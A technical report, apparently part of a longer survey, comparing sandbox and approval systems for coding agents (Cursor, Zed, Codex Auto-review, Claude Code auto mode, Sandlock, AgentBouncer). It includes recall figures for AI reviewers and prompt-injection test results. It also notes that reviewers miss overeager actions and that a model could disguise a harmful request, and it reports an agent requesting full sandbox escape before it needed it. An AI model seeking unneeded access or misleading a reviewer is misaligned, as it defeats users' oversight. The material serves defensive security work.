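In *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user of Cursor 2.5 or later reported that the agent could request `network` despite the deny-all policy, and that the command had network access after the user approved. Cursor's documentation doesn't directly confirm this single report, but the report fits the team's explanation in May, in which a network request is an escalation beyond the policy and the user can approve it.

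The approval probably allows connections to every host. The team's reply equates the request with `networkAccess: true`, and the later name, `full_network`, also suggests this. It's less clear whether the approval covers hosts the user has explicitly denied. Cursor's reference says that a deny entry always blocks, but that passage describes how configuration files combine and doesn't mention approvals.

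Sources conflict on whether a Cursor command with full network access keeps its file limits. *Cursor in agents window can't access github via gh* quotes a message that Cursor 3.6.31 added to the results of sandboxed commands. The message suggests retrying with permissions such as `full_network`, or using `all` "to run outside the sandbox entirely". The contrast implies that `full_network` keeps the file limits. A copy of Cursor's documentation that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published in June is consistent with this, since its examples of commands that can't run in the sandbox are writes outside the workspace and privileged operations. By November, Cursor had added "full network access" to those examples. Taken literally, the new wording means that approving full network access for a command also removes its file limits.

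Cursor's sandbox can combine an open network with file limits, as it does in the network mode that allows every host. So the limits probably stayed in force in mid-2026, but a developer using the November version shouldn't assume the same.

Keeping the file limits would still leave the risk of leaks described earlier, because Cursor's default read setting lets sandboxed commands read the private keys in `~/.ssh`. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a stricter setting that confines reads to the workspace, approved paths and system files. When the agent requests access to another file, the prompt shows the full path and the reason for the request. This prompt is far more precise than the network request, but the sandbox can't always enforce access as precisely. If the user allows `~/notes/*.md`, sandboxed commands can read the whole `~/notes` folder, because the sandbox can't apply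 the pattern.

The effect of `all` is better established. In *Shell Tool Injects 30+ Sandbox Cache Environment Variables*, Cursor confirmed in a reply about version 2.4.36 that `all` turns off both file and network restrictions. But Cursor still redirected build tools to temporary caches, so Gradle, a build tool for Java and Android, didn't use its usual cache and started every build from scratch, even though the command could now write to any of the developer's files.

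### What an administrator can forbid

An administrator on Cursor's Enterprise plan can set which hosts sandboxed commands may reach, and a developer's local files can't weaken that policy. When Cursor announced these controls in version 2.5, it said that an administrator's list replaces the built-in one. As of May 2026, Cursor's *Terminal* also lists controls over whether the sandbox is available, whether it has network access, and whether developers can run everything without prompts.

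None of these clearly stops a developer from approving a request that goes beyond the policy. The November reference says that a value of true always takes precedence for `networkPolicyStrict`, but doesn't explain what the setting does. The name fits the option that the user with the deny-all policy asked for, but an administrator would have to test whether it blocks the override.

Individual developers have a stricter option for unattended work in Cursor's headless mode, which runs without an interactive display. In April, Ghediri asked in *Disable permissions ask in sandbox* for a way to make forbidden commands fail without a prompt. Cursor replied that its interactive command-line tool couldn't do this, but that headless mode silently refuses them and returns the failure to the agent.

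### The name in the request and the label on the button

Naming a permission doesn't help users if the prompt omits it or shows the wrong one. *Command approval prompt always says "Run in sandbox"* describes such a case in Cursor 2.4.28. After `npm ci`, which installs a project's packages, failed in the sandbox, Cursor asked to run it again. The prompt said "Run in Sandbox", but approving it ran the command with full permissions. Cursor replied that this was an interface bug and advised ignoring the label. The user who reported the problem pointed out that any command approved this way might have had access to a whole AWS account. The same user later said that the label had changed to "Run outside sandbox" in version 2.6.13.

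Even when the prompt names the permission correctly, the developer has only broad choices. As of May 2026, the prompt after a sandbox failure offered to skip the command, run it without restrictions, or run it without restrictions and approve it for future use. To add a host, the developer had to edit `sandbox.json`. For the user who quoted Cursor's message about `all`, GitHub's command-line tool had failed because the built-in list includes `github.com` but not `api.github.com`. The tool reported an invalid login token, and the user and the agent spent about 30 minutes on the wrong problem. The user then learned from a forum reply to add one host to the file, which fixed it.

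### Zed's five requests and three durations

Zed's agent can ask for a single host in the prompt itself. Zed's *Sandboxing*, as of August 2026, lists five kinds of access that a prompt can request:

| Request | What approval allows |
|---|---|
| Specific hosts | connections to names such as `github.com` or `*.npmjs.org` |
| Any host | connections anywhere |
| Specific paths | writing to those paths |
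| Unrestricted writes | writing anywhere except Git metadata |
| No sandbox | running a terminal command with no sandbox limits |

The agent requests permission before the action runs and must give a reason, which the prompt displays. The user can approve the request for one action, for the rest of the current thread (a conversation with the agent), or always. Zed stores "always" approvals in its settings file. If a request is too broad, Zed advises users to deny it and tell the agent to ask for less.

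Approving access for one thread lets a developer who expects several downloads allow the registry once without opening it to later work. Cursor's editor had no equivalent in July 2026. According to a reply in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, users could only run a command once, allow it globally or skip it.

Zed's sandbox covers two of the agent's tools, `terminal` and `fetch`, and for `fetch` it limits only which hosts the tool can reach. The tools that edit, move, copy and delete files run outside the sandbox and follow Zed's *Tool Permissions*, which match rules against text such as a file path and have their own prompts. The sandbox also doesn't cover language servers, extensions, the editor's ordinary terminal, its Git client, or external agents running inside Zed. If a user permanently allows terminal commands to run without a sandbox, `fetch` loses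 its host limits as well.

Zed's strictest rule covers Git metadata. A sandboxed command can't write to `.git`, even if the user has approved that path or unrestricted writes. An ordinary commit therefore fails, as it does in Codex's default sandbox, and Zed's agent can commit from the terminal only without a sandbox. Docker also requires running without a sandbox, because sandboxed commands can't open Unix sockets and none of the four narrower requests covers them.

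On Windows, Zed's sandbox works only inside WSL, where it can turn the network fully on or off but can't filter by host. Zed rejects requests for specific hosts there, so an agent that needs one registry has to request access to the whole internet.

### The Rust download in both editors

Suppose the developer asks each agent for the same Rust program with one dependency. Cursor is set to allow only the hosts in `sandbox.json`, which has the deny-all policy shown earlier. Zed runs on macOS or Linux with its default settings. Both sandboxes block Cargo from downloading the dependency.

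Cargo needs access to two hosts and a place to store packages. According to the February report about build tools, Cursor points Cargo's cache at a temporary directory that sandboxed commands can write to, so Cargo doesn't need another writable path. In Zed, the agent would request access to the usual cache directory along with the hosts. The table shows the excess privilege each approval would add.

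| Approval | Unneeded hosts | Unneeded writable paths | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: two hosts in `sandbox.json` | none | none | until the user removes them |
| Cursor: `full_network` | probably every other host | none, if the command stays in the sandbox | one run |
| Cursor: `all` | every other host | everything else the developer can write | one run |
| Zed: two hosts and the cache | none | none | action, thread or always |
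| Zed: any host and the cache | every other host | none | action, thread or always |
| Zed: no sandbox | every other host | everything else the developer can write | action, thread or always |

Both editors can therefore allow the download without granting extra permissions, but only Zed can do it from a prompt. In Cursor, the developer has to know which hosts are needed and list them in a file, and every later command in the project can then reach them. Zed's advantage is smaller if the developer chooses "always", which leaves the hosts open in much the same way.

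Zed's narrow approval limits Cargo, but the code Cargo downloads may later run outside the sandbox. Zed warns that `rust-analyzer`, the language server for Rust, automatically runs a project's procedural macros, which generate code during compilation. The language server runs outside the sandbox, so a malicious macro in a dependency could run with the developer's full access when the editor analyzes the project, even though Cargo downloaded the dependency inside the sandbox.

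### Whether to keep the wider request

The narrow permissions help only if the model requests them. *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions* reports that the agent in Cursor 3.5.17 requested `all` on its first attempt to inspect Java packages, even though the user had already made the directory readable and similar commands had worked in the sandbox earlier in the session. A reply from Cursor attributed this to a message that appears after every sandboxed command and suggests `all`.

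That message was meant to stop agents from repeatedly retrying a blocked command without changing its permissions, a problem described in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026). Cursor began to state which limit had caused a failure and, in some cases, to recommend escalation. Scores on its internal benchmark improved significantly. But Cursor made both changes together, so telling the model what was blocked might have been enough without the recommendation.

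Williams, in *Cursor IDE terminal approval requests*, asked Cursor to show whether a command would get full network access or run outside the sandbox, but concluded that this "probably doesn't make much difference" because the user reviews the command anyway. That is reasonable for a command that prints one file, but not for a package installation, because the install scripts don't appear in the command.

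A way out of the sandbox is still worth keeping. Zed also filters hosts through a proxy, so approving a host may not help programs such as SSH. Zed has no narrower option for commits and Docker commands. Without the no-sandbox request, developers would have to run these commands themselves or turn the sandbox off for the whole session. Claude Code keeps its unsandboxed retry for similar cases.

These cases don't justify suggesting full access after an ordinary blocked download. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that they most often ask to go beyond the sandbox to reach the internet. Many of those requests could presumably be for one or two hosts. Cursor's network filter already has the host's name when it blocks a connection, so Cursor could offer to allow that host and reserve `all` for commands that can't work in the sandbox.

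## Saved rules and automatic review of approvals

A developer who approves the same kind of command many times a day will eventually want to stop answering approval prompts. The harness can save an approval as a rule and apply it to later commands, or a second model can review requests in the developer's place. With either method, an approved escalation in Codex still gives the same access, but a person reviews fewer of the requests.

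### How an approval becomes a rule

Codex keeps its saved rules in text files. Each rule has a prefix, meaning the word or words a command must begin with, and a decision. OpenAI's *Rules*, as of June 2026, lists three decisions:

- `allow` runs the command outside the sandbox without a prompt.
- `prompt` asks the user every time.
- `forbidden` blocks the command.

If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. When a developer adds a command to the allow list from the terminal, Codex writes the rule to a file in the developer's home directory, so an approval given in one project applies in all the others until the developer removes the rule. Claude Code's saved rules have a narrower scope. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command covers future sessions in the same repository.

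A longer prefix matches fewer commands. If C(p) is the set of commands that begin with prefix p, then

C(`gh pr view`) ⊂ C(`gh pr`) ⊂ C(`gh`)

When a command matches the prefix in an `allow` rule, Codex runs it outside the sandbox. Adding words to the prefix makes the rule match fewer commands, but those commands still get full access.

### What a prefix leaves out

In May 2026, OpenAI published some of the rules it uses internally. One allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which use GitHub's command-line tool to display pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). OpenAI's stated reason is that these commands are for read-only inspection. This is close to the best case for a saved rule, because the prefix describes nearly everything the command does.

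Even this rule may cover more than a developer expects. It matches commands for any repository, so the agent can read pull requests wherever the developer's login allows. Strangers write many of the pull requests on public projects, and the text could contain a prompt injection. Another published rule allows three commands for inspecting Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers. One of them, `kubectl get`, can also retrieve stored passwords if the developer's account has permission to read them.

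A rule for every command beginning with `python` is very different, because Python is an interpreter and runs whatever code it receives. The prefix doesn't show what that code will do, which could be anything from formatting a text file to deleting a home directory. The agent may also have just written the code inside the sandbox, where it didn't need approval to create a file.

| Saved prefix | What it matches | What determines the effect |
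|---|---|---|
| `gh pr view` | displaying a pull request in any repository | mostly GitHub's tool |
| `kubectl get` | reading most kinds of Kubernetes resource | the tool and the developer's account |
| `cargo test` | compiling and testing a Rust project | the project's code and its dependencies |
| `python` | any Python program | the program's code |

The `cargo test` row shows a problem with the advice in OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, which recommends precise prefixes such as `cargo test` and `pnpm run lint` over broad ones such as `python` and `curl`. Precise prefixes prevent some accidents, since an agent can't use them to run an arbitrary one-line program. But `cargo test` runs tests stored in the workspace, and `pnpm run lint` runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists under that name. The agent can usually edit the tests and the configuration file, and the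 saved rule then lets the edited version run outside the sandbox.

A prefix can also be too narrow. If the repository option comes before `view`, the command does the same thing but no longer matches the `gh pr view` rule. Anthropic calls Claude Code patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile" for similar reasons. For example, a rule meant to limit `curl` to GitHub addresses fails to match if an option comes before the address.

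Codex splits a simple chain of commands and checks each one separately, so a rule for `git add` doesn't approve a deletion on the same line. If the line uses more complicated shell features, such as saving output to a file, Codex treats the whole line as one command, and the rule for the program inside usually won't match. Codex then asks the developer to approve something that seemed already allowed, which makes a broader rule more appealing.

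### Broad rules in practice

Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed all commands beginning with `python`, but gave no percentage. One configuration file allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. These users worked at the company that makes Codex, so inexperience is probably not the main reason for such broad rules.

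Codex can suggest a rule when the model requests an escalation, and some of its suggestions were too broad. *chore(core) Restrict model-suggested rules (#11671)*, an OpenAI change probably made in February 2026, stops Codex from showing 46 of these suggestions, including `python`, `bash`, `node`, `git` and `sudo`. Users can still write the same rules by hand, and any they had already saved still work. The list of blocked suggestions omits `curl`, which can send data to any host. *From Approval to Abuse*, a paper from October 2026, warns that agents can be led to request broader saved rules than their tasks need.

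Around the same time, OpenAI extended `python3` rules to cover programs written directly into the command (viyatb-oai and Hurd, 2026, *fix(core): canonicalize wrapper approvals and support heredoc prefix*). This was reasonable as a convenience, because a `python3` rule already allowed any program saved in a file. But Codex still matches only on the word `python3`, even when the command contains the whole program and Codex could read it.

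Broad rules are common among Claude Code users too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command.

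It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, but very broad rules were common either way. In the first case, nearly everyone who created a rule created a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of active users had a very broad rule.

A `python` allow rule can have much the same effect in both products. An allow rule in Claude Code doesn't turn the sandbox off, but the sandbox is off by default, and the rule can also approve a retry outside it.

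### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which may be a sign of approval fatigue. By August, the company reported a figure of 97%.

Anthropic tested how carefully people read these prompts in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

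The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than developers who were, so 13.6% may underestimate the figure for ordinary use. The decline during sessions is better evidence of fatigue because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study while making auto mode the default.

People would probably refuse an all-or-nothing approval even less often, because the commands in this study looked dangerous and `cargo build` looks routine.

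### Auto-review changes who decides

OpenAI released Auto-review, a reviewing agent for Codex, in April 2026. It answers requests that would otherwise go to the user, including escalations, blocked network requests and edits to files outside the workspace. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *permission modes* told desktop app users to enable it in settings first and warned that it "can make mistakes".

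The reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript of the session. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, the transcript typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, such as opening a file, but rarely does.

Anthropic's classifier receives less information than Codex's reviewer. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier received the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or Claude's explanations. Anthropic removed the results because they may contain hostile text, and the explanations because Claude might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Codex's reviewer has more context for judging an unusual request, but a prompt injection in a tool result could reach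 the reviewer as well as the agent.

OpenAI designed the reviewer to deny actions such as:

- sending secrets or private data to untrusted destinations
- searching for passwords and access tokens
- weakening security broadly or persistently
- destroying data in ways that are hard to reverse

The user's intent matters as well, and the reviewer may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.

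After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to try to reach the same result indirectly. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can deny it again.

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", so an approval from the reviewer gives a command as much access as one from the developer. An approved `require_escalated` request still removes the whole sandbox, although a denial may prompt the agent to request less access.

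In the earlier example of a Rust program with one dependency, the agent asks to run `cargo build` outside the sandbox. The reviewer can see that the user asked for the program and that the download failed, so it would probably approve. But Cargo hasn't downloaded the dependency yet, so even a careful reviewer can't inspect any build script in it before deciding.

### What the 99% approval rate measures

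Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode. In the snapshot described earlier, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode it would have stopped for all 720 requests, 240 times as often.

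OpenAI gives two approval rates, and both measure usability. On a sample of internal work from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated actions. The "effective" rate for all actions was 99.93%, which includes the large majority that stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. OpenAI says it measured acceptance "against user-approved queries". If the sample contained only requests that users had already approved, the 99.1% measures how often the reviewer agreed with those approvals, not how often it would catch a request that someone should have refused.

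A high approval rate is compatible with both good and bad reviewing. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, r the share of dangerous requests the reviewer denies, and f the share of harmless requests it denies by mistake. The approval rate is

A = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − r)

If 1% of requests are dangerous, raising r from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Suppose seven of the 720 requests in the snapshot were dangerous. The real number is unknown, but three very different reviewers would then have similar approval rates:

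| Reviewer | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| denies only the dangerous requests | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| denies seven requests at random | usually all 7 | usually 7 | 99% |
| approves everything | 7 | 0 | 100% |

If most requests are for ordinary downloads and simple scripts, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them, so a 99% approval rate does not show that the reviewer is careless.

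OpenAI presents its reviewer's 99% approval rate as a success, while Anthropic treats its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many approve by reflex. Neither rate supports its conclusion without other evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, and its tester study is much better evidence of carelessness than the 97% rate. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may simply prefer another approach.

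### How often the reviewer catches dangerous requests

Judging safety requires estimating r, which researchers usually call recall. Real work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous requests to estimate it well, so Trębacz and colleagues also used artificial cases.

| Test | What the reviewer has to deny | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
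| Prompt injection | running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench (Hard) | at least one action in a longer sequence | 96.1% |

The prompt injection result falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. That judgment may well be right, but the score then depends partly on what the researchers count as dangerous.

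The overeager actions are probably more relevant to everyday use, because they don't require an attacker. Codex's reviewer missed about one in ten of them. Anthropic's first published results for its own classifier suggest that real cases may be harder. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data but 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, though the two sets test different behavior and 52 is a small sample. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Codex's reviewer also weighs consent and could make the same mistake.

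Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, tested both products in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each one ten times. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% in Full Access mode. The sandbox was on with Auto-review and off in Full Access mode, so the reviewer may not account for all of the difference. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the classifier had little to prevent.

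The comparison between companies needs more caution because Anthropic paid for the test, which used a shared browser tool instead of either company's own. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the reviewer doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. A model trying to deceive the reviewer could also make a harmful request look ordinary.

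Whether Auto-review makes someone safer depends on what they would use instead. In a July 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that accidental file deletions by GPT-5.6 most commonly happened in Full Access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review, though he gave no counts. Auto-review clearly gives some protection to someone who would otherwise work that way. Anthropic says its auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully read every request, and the same is probably true of Auto-review.

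### Rules that bypass the reviewer

Auto-review considers only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. If a saved rule already allows a command to run outside the sandbox, no request reaches the reviewer. A developer who has a saved rule allowing `python` and later turns on Auto-review may wrongly assume that the reviewer checks Python programs. OpenAI warns that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" the reviewer is meant to guard.

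Claude Code handles this better in auto mode, where it sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as those for Python, and has the classifier review the commands instead. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic also counts rules for package managers' run commands among these broad rules, and acknowledges that no list of them can be complete.

Codex rules can also make approval stricter. A developer can mark a prefix as `forbidden`, and administrators can impose restrictive rules on everyone in a company. According to Releasebot, the documentation for version 0.167.0, from November 2026, also covers command rules that "require fresh human approval". These would suit commands the developer wants to decide on each time, such as a production deployment.

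OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox to allow routine commands before configuring the reviewer to approve them. If an agent keeps asking to write to a neighboring project, the developer can make that directory writable so the command can run inside the sandbox.

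## Sandlock and AgentBouncer: permissions set for each step or file access

Making a directory writable for one command usually makes it writable for every later command too. Two research systems from 2026 grant narrower access. Sandlock, from May, can set separate limits for each step of a task. AgentBouncer, from November, decides whether to allow individual operations, such as opening a file, while a command is running.

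### How Sandlock limits a process

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox for the many short commands that an agent runs during a task. The sandbox needs no administrator rights or containers. Some rules can be set before a command runs, such as one that lets it write only in the project. Sandlock gives these rules to Landlock, and the kernel enforces them. Other rules depend on what the command does as it runs. For example, Sandlock can't tell whether a connection goes to an allowed host until the program supplies the address, so a supervisor program outside the sandbox decides at that point.

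To run a command, Sandlock starts a new process, applies the Landlock rules and installs a seccomp filter. The process then waits until the supervisor is ready. The filter blocks some system calls outright and lets most others through. For the rest, the kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor.

The filter can't read the address a program wants to connect to, so the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection on the program's behalf. If the supervisor only checked the address and let the original call continue, the program could change the address after the check. File paths have the same problem, so Sandlock leaves rules about paths to Landlock.

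Sandlock looks up the addresses of each allowed host once, when the sandbox starts, and uses them for the whole run. This prevents DNS rebinding but rules out wildcards such as `*.npmjs.org`. A long-running command would presumably lose access if a service moved to a new address. Sandlock can also limit web requests by method and path, which could allow downloads from one GitHub project without allowing uploads. For HTTPS, this works only if the program trusts Sandlock's certificate.

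### Installing and testing under different limits

Wang and Zheng use a Node.js project to explain why a single fixed policy works poorly for agents. `npm install` needs the network and must write to `node_modules`, the directory where npm puts packages. The tests that follow only need to run the code that is already there. If both steps share a policy, the tests keep access that only the installation needed.

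They don't list the exact permissions, but a plausible version looks like this:

| | Install | Test | One policy for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (read) | the project, Node.js, system libraries, npm's cache | the project, Node.js, system libraries | the project, Node.js, system libraries, npm's cache |
| W (write) | `node_modules`, the lock file, npm's cache, temporary files | temporary files | `node_modules`, the lock file, npm's cache, temporary files |
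| H (hosts) | `registry.npmjs.org` | none | `registry.npmjs.org` |

The lock file records which version of each package npm installed. Under the shared policy, the excess privilege during the tests is

({npm's cache}, {`node_modules`, lock file, npm's cache}, {`registry.npmjs.org`})

and with separate policies it is empty.

In the install stage, npm downloads the packages and runs their install scripts. The scripts can contact only the registry, and they can't change the project's source code. They also can't read the developer's SSH keys, because Sandlock blocks any path the policy doesn't grant. Codex, Claude Code and Cursor leave most of the disk readable by default.

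The test stage starts as a new process with the smaller policy. The tests call the packages' code, so it runs again, but it can no longer send the project's source code anywhere or alter the installed packages. If a malicious install script planted code in `node_modules` during the first stage, that code would now run under the tighter limits. It would still have the developer's full access if the developer later started the program outside the sandbox.

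Even when the task is split, it's still hard to predict what a build needs. If the tests save a coverage report in the project or connect to a database, they fail under this policy until someone widens it. The installation may also need a second host for a compiled file, as in the image-processing example. But a mistake in one stage's policy doesn't have to affect the other. A developer who adds `github.com` for the installation can still run the tests with no network.

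#### Switching limits during a run

The simplest way to get two stages is for the harness to run two commands, each in its own sandbox. But an agent may write `npm install && npm test` on one line, or call a script that does both. For these cases, Sandlock lets the harness supply a callback, a function that Sandlock calls before the command takes certain actions, such as starting another program. The callback could detect the test runner starting and remove network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng have this method in mind in their npm example.

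The callback has to identify the test runner by name, and a program's name is easy to change, so Wang and Zheng use the name only to tighten limits. If the test runner starts under a different name, the network stays open. When the harness can detect where the installation ends, it is safer to run the installation and the tests as separate commands.

#### Passing data between stages

Stages can also run together, with a pipe passing the output of one to the next. In Wang and Zheng's code example, the first stage reads a private data file and the second converts the text to capital letters. The second stage receives the text but can't open the file or anything else in the same directory.

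The same arrangement can limit the damage from a prompt injection. One stage could read an untrusted web page without network access, while another contacts a server but never receives the page. If an agent follows hostile instructions in the first stage, it can't leak anything over the network from there. However, Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipe, so a hijacked stage can still send misleading text to the next one. Someone also has to decide how to divide the work, which is difficult when a single step needs private data, untrusted text and the network.

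Sandlock can also write file changes to a separate copy, so the user can review them before keeping or discarding them. It can't hold back network traffic this way, so discarding the files from a bad installation doesn't undo any upload the installation made.

### Sandlock's measured costs

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the time needed to start a trivial command. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish, but that comparison assumes a new container for every command. A harness that keeps one container open for a whole session incurs most of the overhead only once.

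Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled 75,200 write requests per second with Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. Rules about particular hosts slow communication more, because the supervisor handles each message. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, a delay a developer wouldn't notice when downloading a package.

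Redis is an odd benchmark for a tool meant for coding agents, because it mostly answers requests, while a package installation creates thousands of small files. If Sandlock is holding back file changes, the supervisor has to handle many of those file operations, and Wang and Zheng didn't time that. They also didn't measure an installation and its tests under separate policies, since the npm example is only an illustration.

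Wang and Zheng ran ten short tests to check that the limits worked, such as trying to read a file outside the allowed directories or connect to a host that wasn't on the list. All ten gave the expected result. Python, `make`, Node.js and the test tool `pytest` ran unmodified once the policy included their temporary directories. Wang and Zheng leave a wider study of compatibility to future work.

Sandlock isn't designed to protect against flaws in the Linux kernel, attackers who already have administrator rights, side channels (information leaks through indirect signals such as timing) or programs that deliberately exhaust the kernel's resources. Wang and Zheng recommend using a small virtual machine instead when running hostile programs from many users on one machine.

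All of these results come from Sandlock's developers. Wang (2026), the founder of Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock, restated the Docker comparison in the description of an October conference talk. The code is public, so others could rerun the tests.

#### Sandlock inside another product

PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, offers Sandlock as a way to run untrusted code. GitLab's *PraisonAI SandlockSandbox falls back to unrestricted subprocess execution when Landlock is unavailable* (2026) describes a serious flaw. If Landlock wasn't available, PraisonAI ran the code as an ordinary process without warning. The code could then read files outside the allowed directory and use the network, even with `network=False` set. Version 4.5.110 introduced the flaw, and version 4.6.61 fixed it.

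The mistake was in PraisonAI's code. According to Wang and Zheng, Sandlock needs Landlock features that require Linux 6.12 or later, and it will not start without them. By August 2026, Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) had settings that let developers run Sandlock on older kernels with weaker protection. The developer has to choose those settings, but someone using a product built on Sandlock might not know about the choice.

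PraisonAI is evidence that Sandlock is used outside research, though not that it is widely used. Landlock itself has more users. The Landlock project lists NVIDIA OpenShell, another sandboxing tool for agents, among them, and Codex uses Landlock as a fallback on Linux.

### How AgentBouncer decides about one access

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks permissions while a command runs, so it doesn't need a complete policy beforehand. When the command makes a system call to use a file, start a program, open a connection or control another process, the kernel pauses the command and passes the call to AgentBouncer. If AgentBouncer denies the call, the program gets an ordinary permission error, and the rest of the command can continue.

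AgentBouncer reduces each call to an operation and a resource, such as deleting a particular file. For files, it also records whether the operation reads or writes. It then looks for an answer in four places, in this order:

1. its earlier decisions in the same task about the same operation and resource
2. a fixed list of 60 rules that allow common operations, such as running system programs
3. its earlier decisions that cover a whole directory or group of web addresses
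4. a language model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter

The arbiter receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for making it and the access the command requests. It has to judge whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It should deny anything unsafe, even if the task seems to require it, and allow anything clearly safe, even if the purpose isn't clear yet. Between these cases, the less necessary the access looks, the more certain the arbiter has to be that it is safe.

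The arbiter can therefore allow an access for one request and deny it for another. For example, the agent has a good reason to edit `~/.bashrc`, a shell startup file, if the user asks it to add a directory to the list of places where the shell looks for programs. The arbiter should deny that edit if the user asks only for a change to the project's README.

When the arbiter allows an access, it can extend the approval to a parent directory, such as the temporary folder for a test run. In the three-set model, an ordinary approval to write adds one path to W, while an extended approval adds every path below the chosen directory. Extending approvals saves time but can restore some of the excess privilege the system is meant to avoid.

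#### Network requests

AgentBouncer covers the network as well as files. It blocks any outside connection that doesn't go through its proxy, and the proxy decrypts HTTPS so that the arbiter can inspect the full address and content of each request. For other protocols sent through the proxy, the arbiter receives only the host and port.

In the example of a Rust program with one dependency, the arbiter would evaluate Cargo's requests to the registry and its writes to the cache while `cargo build` was running. If the dependency's build script then tried to read a private key, the arbiter would decide on that separately. Codex's Auto-review instead makes one decision about the whole command.

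### The AgentBouncer tests

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks. They took 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or overwriting system files, and gave the agent each one in four ways:

- an instruction in the task description
- a malicious tool
- a malicious script already on the computer
- harmful code in the project that runs during testing or when a program imports it

The agent was also trying to fix a real software bug from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. The researchers ran the 85 tasks without attacks to measure ordinary work. The agent and the arbiter both used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model.

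The table compares AgentBouncer with five other defenses and a baseline with no supervision. A failed call is a harmless tool call that returned an error or timed out because of the defense.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Failed calls without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | none |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules about commands) | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
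| LlamaGuard-Prompt (a model checks the initial prompt) | 84.12% | 75.29% | not measured |
| LlamaGuard-Tool (a model checks each tool call) | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| Drift (a model compares tool calls with a plan) | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel (a model reviews system events afterwards) | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer stopped far more attacks than any other defense that left the agent able to work. The small differences in completed tasks probably mean little, since each task accounts for more than one percentage point. The comparison with AgentSentinel is more informative because both systems look at what a command does. AgentSentinel checks an event after it has happened and then ends the process. In 24 attacks, the full damage had already been done by then.

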